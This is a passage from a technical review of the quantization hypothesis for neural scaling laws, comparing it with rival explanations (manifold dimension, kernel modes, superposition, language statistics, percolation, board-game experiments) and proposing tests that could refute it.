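| Purely recurrent | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.26) | 0.15 | 0.23 (0.19 to 0.26) |

As the argument predicts, the exponents show no clear difference between architectures, but the intervals are wide enough to allow substantial differences. The intervals are also too wide to test the relation between the two exponents. The transformer's exponents match that relation well, but they are equally compatible with the data exponent being the larger of the two.

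Because the free fits were uncertain, the researchers fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every architecture and compared the remaining constants. The data coefficient $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the intervals did not overlap. With these exponents, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data as the hybrid to make the data term equally small. The parameter coefficient and the floor did not clearly differ.

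This comparison uses equal exponents, which the simple model in the theory behind it does not allow. If $\alpha_N$ is 0.22, the data exponent should be 0.18. The hybrid's advantage may well be real, given how the full-sized model performed, but the size of the difference in $B$ depends on exponents that contradict the hypothesis.

The argument also allows for a lower floor, a lower parameter coefficient, a lower data coefficient or any combination of these. Merrill and colleagues concluded that the version in which inexpressible quanta need more examples, but not more parameters, fits their results best. They chose this version after seeing the results, so the agreement is not a successful prediction. They present the theory as a plausible explanation for future work to test.

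The paper's closest thing to a test of the argument gave evidence against it. The recurrent layers can represent swaps because their updates can reverse the sign of part of the memory. When the researchers removed this ability, the hybrid's accuracy on the task with 128 swaps fell from 100 to 57 per cent. But at the largest size in the scaling study, its score on a set of mathematics, code and question-answering benchmarks barely changed. The restricted hybrid scored 0.667 bits per byte, the full hybrid 0.669 and the transformer 0.682, where lower is better. The hybrid's advantage on ordinary text therefore does not seem to come from this ability. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the possible conflict, but note that the restricted layers might still express some other tasks that transformers cannot.

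Hybrids with a different recurrent layer, Mamba2, scaled less well than theirs. This fits the argument because Mamba2 is less expressive, but Mamba2 also differs in other ways that could affect training.

The preferred version of the theory, in which inexpressible quanta need more examples but not more parameters, makes a sharper prediction when data are the limit. A more expressive architecture should learn those quanta sooner and all the others at the same time as before, so the hybrid's advantage should be confined to tokens that depend on something a transformer cannot express. Researchers could check this by comparing the two models' losses token by token. An equal improvement on simple phrases and on text that requires tracking changes would count against this version. If inexpressible quanta also took up more parameters, the improvement could spread to other tokens, because a more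 expressive architecture would have parameters left over for other skills.

A cleaner experiment would use artificial data in which researchers know what share of the subtasks each architecture can express. They could vary that share and check whether the coefficients change by the predicted amounts while the exponents stay the same.

### Faster progress than a fixed law predicts

All these laws describe what happens when developers scale up a fixed training method. They do not predict how quickly the methods will improve. Michaud's January 2026 essay also commented on a possible plateau in pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text, but those remarks are now out of date. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) recorded how well its base models predict unseen text from the company's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used these data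 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Under the joint law, better methods could produce the acceleration by lowering $A$ or $B$, so that a network needs fewer parameters or examples for each quantum. But a continuous theory of learning could explain it equally well if networks now improve more, though still gradually, with the same resources. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to see how the loss on individual tokens fell during the same period.

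## Rival explanations of scaling laws

Several theories derive power-law scaling without assuming that networks learn in discrete units, so a good fit to a scaling law does not favour the quantization hypothesis over these theories. The theories differ more in their predictions about individual tasks and the effects of changing the training data.

### Fitting a smooth function more closely

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), treat learning as approximating a smooth function. They assume realistic inputs lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. Photographs of a chair on a turntable, for example, each contain millions of pixel values but vary along only one dimension.

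A network with $N$ parameters can divide a $d$-dimensional surface into roughly $N$ regions, each with a width proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, and fit a simple function in each. If that function is a constant, the error is proportional to the width, so the squared error is proportional to $N^{-2/d}$. If it is linear, as in ReLU networks, the error is proportional to the square of the width, and the squared error to $N^{-4/d}$. In general,

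$$L(N) - L_\infty \propto N^{-c/d}$$

with $c$ equal to 4 for a ReLU network and a typical smooth function. More training data narrows the gaps between examples in the same way, so $\alpha_D$ is also $c/d$.

Doubling the number of parameters cuts the squared error by 75 per cent when the data has two dimensions, but by only 7 per cent when it has 40. Data with many dimensions would therefore produce slow improvement even without a long tail of rare skills. Testing this on language would require measuring the number of dimensions, $d$, separately. The Pythia exponent of 0.083 implies about 48 dimensions, and the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 implies about 11.

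### Learning many patterns at once

Kernel theories are mathematically closer to the quanta model. A kernel is a fixed rule for how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from similar training examples. Very wide networks behave like this under certain training conditions. Blake Bordelon, Jamie Simon, Yasaman Bahri and their colleagues have analysed such learning by splitting the target function into modes, patterns that extend across all inputs, much as one can split a sound into frequencies. In the simplest case, without noise, the share of the $k$-th mode that the learner has picked up after $D$ examples is

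$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa}, \qquad \text{where } \kappa \text{ satisfies } \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa} = D$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the strength of mode $k$. As $D$ grows, $\kappa$ falls and the model learns weaker modes. The error is roughly the sum of each mode's contribution times the square of its unlearned share. If the strengths and contributions both fall as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the error is proportional to $D^{-\alpha}$.

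This resembles the sum over missing quanta, but there is no sharp line between learned and unlearned modes. For $\alpha = 0.4$, when 100 modes are at least 95 per cent learned, about 6,600 others are between 5 and 95 per cent learned. The corresponding number in Nam and colleagues' model of separate skills was 36.

The data exponent also differs. In the quanta model, only a fraction $p_k$ of the examples help with the $k$-th quantum, which is why $\alpha_D$ is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. In kernel regression, every example carries information about every mode, so $\alpha_D$ is $\alpha$, the same as $\alpha_N$. Both smooth theories therefore predict equal exponents for data and parameters, at least in their simplest forms. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are closer to equal than to the quanta prediction, though other measurements differ.

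The main weakness of kernel theories is that they use a fixed similarity rule, whereas language models learn which features of text matter. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that such theories therefore offer limited guidance on how modern models scale with data.

### Interference between features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition, the storing of features in overlapping directions, can itself produce a scaling law. They trained small networks to compress a long list of features, some active more often than others, into $m$ numbers and then reconstruct the list. They adjusted the weight decay to control how many features the network tried to represent.

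With weak superposition, a network of width $m$ represents roughly the $m$ most common features perfectly and ignores the rest. The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the missing features, which is the quanta formula with $m$ in place of $n$. With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, but the features interfere with each other. If many feature directions are spread as evenly as possible through $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about $1/m$. The loss from interference is then also proportional to $1/m$, so doubling the width halves it. The features in this model are discrete, but the network improves on them gradually.

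The result was nearly the same whether the frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly. Only very steep power laws changed it. When frequencies were proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the exponent for width was about 1 for $\alpha$ up to 0.5 and about $2\alpha$ above that.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps in the output layer fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $m^{-0.91}$. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as about $m^{2.5}$, so if this part of the loss fell as $1/m$, $\alpha_N$ would be about 0.40, not far from the refitted 0.35.

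This is a good match for such a simple theory, but wider models are usually deeper too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that measurements of the output layer do not identify the cause of scaling in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues expect the computation in the transformer layers to add a separate loss, which their model leaves out. Quanta could still describe that computation. Liu and colleagues also did not study how loss scales with data or training time. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies training time in a simplified model. Without superposition, the exponents in this model depend on the statistics of the data. Superposition mixes the features and removes that dependence.

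### Predicting the exponent from the text

Cagnetta and colleagues derived the data exponent from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly longer contexts reduce uncertainty about the next token. Given the previous $n$ tokens, this uncertainty approaches its minimum as $n^{-\gamma}$. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, which they describe as $n^{-\beta}$.

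The argument has three steps:

1. A model can use tokens at distance $n$ only if the training data reveal how they are related to the next token. In a sample of $D$ tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of a size proportional to $D^{-1/2}$.
2. Real correlations exceed this noise up to a distance $n^*$ at which $n^{-\beta}$ equals $D^{-1/2}$, so $n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$.
3. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, the remaining loss comes from the context it cannot yet use. The reducible loss is proportional to $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, which gives

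$$\alpha_D = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, $\gamma$ was 0.325 and $\beta$ was 0.88. Doubling the usable context therefore takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the reducible loss by about 20 per cent. The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. The exponents measured by training transformers agreed with these predictions within the error margins over most of the range of dataset sizes.

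The prediction depends on trained models as well as the text, because $\gamma$ had to be estimated from the models' losses. However, different architectures gave nearly the same value. Scale is a greater limitation, since the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens.

The quanta model makes no comparable prediction for language, because nobody can measure how often each quantum is used in a text. Still, the two theories may be compatible. Relationships between tokens at a given distance become detectable only once the dataset is large enough, much as a quantum needs a minimum number of examples to be learned. Cagnetta and colleagues also average the loss over all tokens with the same amount of context, so their results are consistent with the loss on individual tokens falling either suddenly or gradually.

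### One surface or many clusters

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) proposes a model in which the smooth and discrete theories apply under different conditions. It represents all possible inputs as points on a grid and links neighbouring points at random. A link means that the same function can handle both points. Linked points form clusters, and different clusters can need different functions. A language model, for example, might need one function for sonnets and another for Python code.

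Percolation theory, which physicists use to study how fluids pass through porous rock, describes how such clusters grow. If links are rare, the clusters are small and separate. Above a critical share of links, one giant cluster dominates, and the task is to approximate a single function on a connected surface, as Sharma and Kaplan assumed. At the critical point, cluster sizes follow a power law. In six or more dimensions, the size of the $k$-th largest cluster is proportional to $k^{-2}$. If each cluster is a quantum, this gives $\alpha = 1$ without assuming a power law.

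Brill's quanta are not all-or-nothing, however, because a network has to approximate a smooth function on each cluster. If the network devotes capacity $n_k$ to the $k$-th cluster, the loss from that cluster is proportional to

$$k^{-(\alpha+1)}\, n_k^{-c/d}$$

When $c/d$ is much larger than $\alpha$, each cluster needs little capacity, and the total loss depends on how many clusters the network has learned. This reproduces the quanta model's scaling law. When $c/d$ is much smaller than $\alpha$, the network uses most of its capacity to refine its fit on a few large clusters, and the scaling exponent is $c/d$. Clusters at the critical point have four dimensions, so $c/d$ is 1 for a ReLU network. This equals $\alpha$, so the network is on the boundary between the two cases.

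Brill concludes that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, so even a prediction that depends on only one quantum may improve smoothly. This is very close to Michaud's weak quanta hypothesis.

The numerical predictions are harder to assess. The data exponent should be 0.5, which is higher than most measurements. Brill interprets this value as the best exponent a model could achieve. The parameter exponent should be 1 if a network's capacity is proportional to its number of parameters, or about 0.39 if it is proportional to its width. Only the second value is close to the refitted Chinchilla exponent, and Brill leaves open which assumption is right. Brill tested the formulas with nearest-neighbour regression on simulated clusters, with each point's cluster given in advance. It is still unknown whether language contains such clusters or whether neural networks would find them.

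### Where the power law comes from

The power law in use frequencies could come from percolation, or from the tree of increasingly specialised skills in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) instead starts from the frequencies of words. If these follow a power law (Zipf's law), the number of different words should grow as a power of the length of the text (Heaps' law). With further assumptions, part of the text's total information grows in a similar way (Hilberg's hypothesis), and a scaling law for loss follows. The paper leaves open why information in language scales like this. The argument does not involve skills, so Zipf's law could lead to scaling laws even if there are no quanta.

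Scaling laws may not require a power law in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links. The links were random, so most nodes had a similar number of them, and neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law. The reducible loss still followed a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve, which Hutter's model gives for equally common features, fitted much worse.

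One reason may be that the networks had to learn probabilities. If a walk moves from one node to each of 12 others equally often, a learner that counts the moves will approach the right probabilities gradually, and its excess loss will fall as $1/D$. Because its estimates improve by degrees, we can't class a probability as simply learned or not learned.

These exponents are far larger than those for language, so random walks do not explain why language models improve so slowly. But they do show that a power law in the loss doesn't imply power-law frequencies. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on text generated by progressively simpler language models. The exponent for parameters changed steadily while the one for data stayed near 0.5, but in the quanta model the two should change together.

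### A test in board games

In board games, researchers can count how often each situation occurs. Neumann and Gros (2024) studied agents trained with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself, in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of the $k$-th most common board position was proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1.

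Branching explains most of why a Connect Four position's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, counting from the most common position. The game has seven opening moves, so with random play each position after the first move is one-seventh as common as the starting position. After two moves there are about 49 positions, each about one forty-ninth as common as the starting position.

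Agents had lower losses on common positions than on rare ones, even though common positions come early in the game and take a conventional solver far longer to evaluate. This is good evidence that frequency can matter more than difficulty, as the second claim of the hypothesis requires. But the loss rose smoothly with rank, with no step between learned and unlearned positions. Neumann and Gros think this is because positions are not independent quanta. Positions could not be the quanta of the simple model, because it requires frequencies to fall faster than $1/k$ and theirs do not.

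They also varied the amount of randomness in trained agents' choice of moves. This changed both the distribution of positions and the exponent relating playing strength to network size, even in a range where the agents' judgement of good moves did not get worse. The result supports a link between the frequencies of positions and scaling. But because the agents had already finished training, it concerns the positions on which researchers test an agent, and does not show that the frequencies in training determine what the agent learns.

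Two other games, Oware and Checkers, have an unusual distribution of position frequencies. Players remove pieces from the board, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become very common. In both games, playing strength increased with network size up to a point, then fell. The larger Oware networks had lower losses on late positions but higher losses on early ones, which matter more for winning. During training, the largest network first improved on early positions and then got worse on them.

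This conflicts with the idea that a larger network keeps all the quanta of a smaller one and adds more. Neumann and Gros suspect that the networks forget because self-play keeps changing the estimated value of early positions, while the values of late positions hardly change. A language model trained on fixed text would not have that problem. The link to frequency is also only a correlation, and removing all late positions from the training data did not restore normal scaling in Oware.

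### Where the predictions differ

The table compares the theories in their simplest forms. Most of the papers do not discuss random seeds, so the entries in that column are inferences from each theory's assumptions.

| Theory | Loss on a single task | Results across seeds | Data exponent | Effect of steeper use frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta | Flat, then a sudden drop | Two peaks near the scale where networks learn the task | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | Exponents rise |
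| Function approximation | Gradual fall | One peak | $c/d$, same as for parameters | None on the exponent, unless the dimension changes |
| Kernel | Gradual fall, strongest patterns first | One peak | $\alpha$, same as for parameters | Exponents rise if the modes' strengths fall more steeply too |
| Strong superposition | Gradual fall | One peak | No prediction | Width exponent stays near 1 until $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5 |
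| Language statistics | No prediction for single tokens | No prediction | $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | None, unless $\gamma$ or $\beta$ changes |
| Percolation, at the critical point | Flat at first, then a gradual fall | Mostly one peak | 0.5 for ReLU networks | Unclear, because the theory assumes uniform sampling |

Changing the frequencies could settle the disagreement between the quanta model and strong superposition. The quanta model predicts that raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4 would also raise $\alpha_N$ from 0.1 to 0.4, whereas strong superposition predicts that the exponent for width would stay near 1. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents of current language models are fixed, and that changes to the data or architecture affect only the coefficients. On multitask sparse parity, $\alpha_N$ did rise with $\alpha$, but nobody knows whether the same would happen with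 language. The experiment would not distinguish quanta from kernel modes, since both predict higher exponents.

Comparing the exponents for data and parameters is less promising, because the quanta model and the kernel theory predict nearly the same data exponent when $\alpha$ is as small as Pythia's. Researchers could measure the difference at $\alpha = 0.4$, where the quanta model predicts 0.29 and the kernel theory predicts 0.40.

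Single-task curves and repeated runs test discreteness more directly. The smooth theories do not readily explain why runs in Zhao and colleagues' experiments fell into two groups. The quanta model does not readily explain the intermediate losses Michaud found on many tokens, unless those tokens depend on several quanta.

### Can an experiment refute the hypothesis?

Michaud admitted in the 2026 essay that no clean experiment could yet falsify the hypothesis. That seems right for its central claim, that everything a network learns is discrete, because enough small quanta can approximate any gradual curve.

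The model that Michaud and colleagues built from the quantization hypothesis in 2023 predicted specific exponents and a fixed learning order, and experiments have contradicted both in some settings. Supporters can relax the model's assumptions, but each change leaves it with fewer testable predictions.

Some of the rival theories have a similar problem. Function approximation can match any exponent if one can choose the dimension freely, and percolation can match different parameter-scaling exponents depending on how one measures capacity. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory is easier to falsify because it has no constants to fit to the scaling curve.

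*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026), which Michaud co-authored, argues that a theory of training, internal representations and performance is already emerging. For quanta to be part of such a theory, their supporters would have to predict results for particular tokens in advance. Suppose they claimed that each token in a certain set depended on at most three quanta. A network can have or lack each of the three, so there are at most eight combinations. Across many fully trained networks of different sizes and seeds, the losses on each token should then cluster around no more than eight values, apart from small variations between runs. If the losses instead spread continuously from high to low, the claim would be wrong for those tokens.
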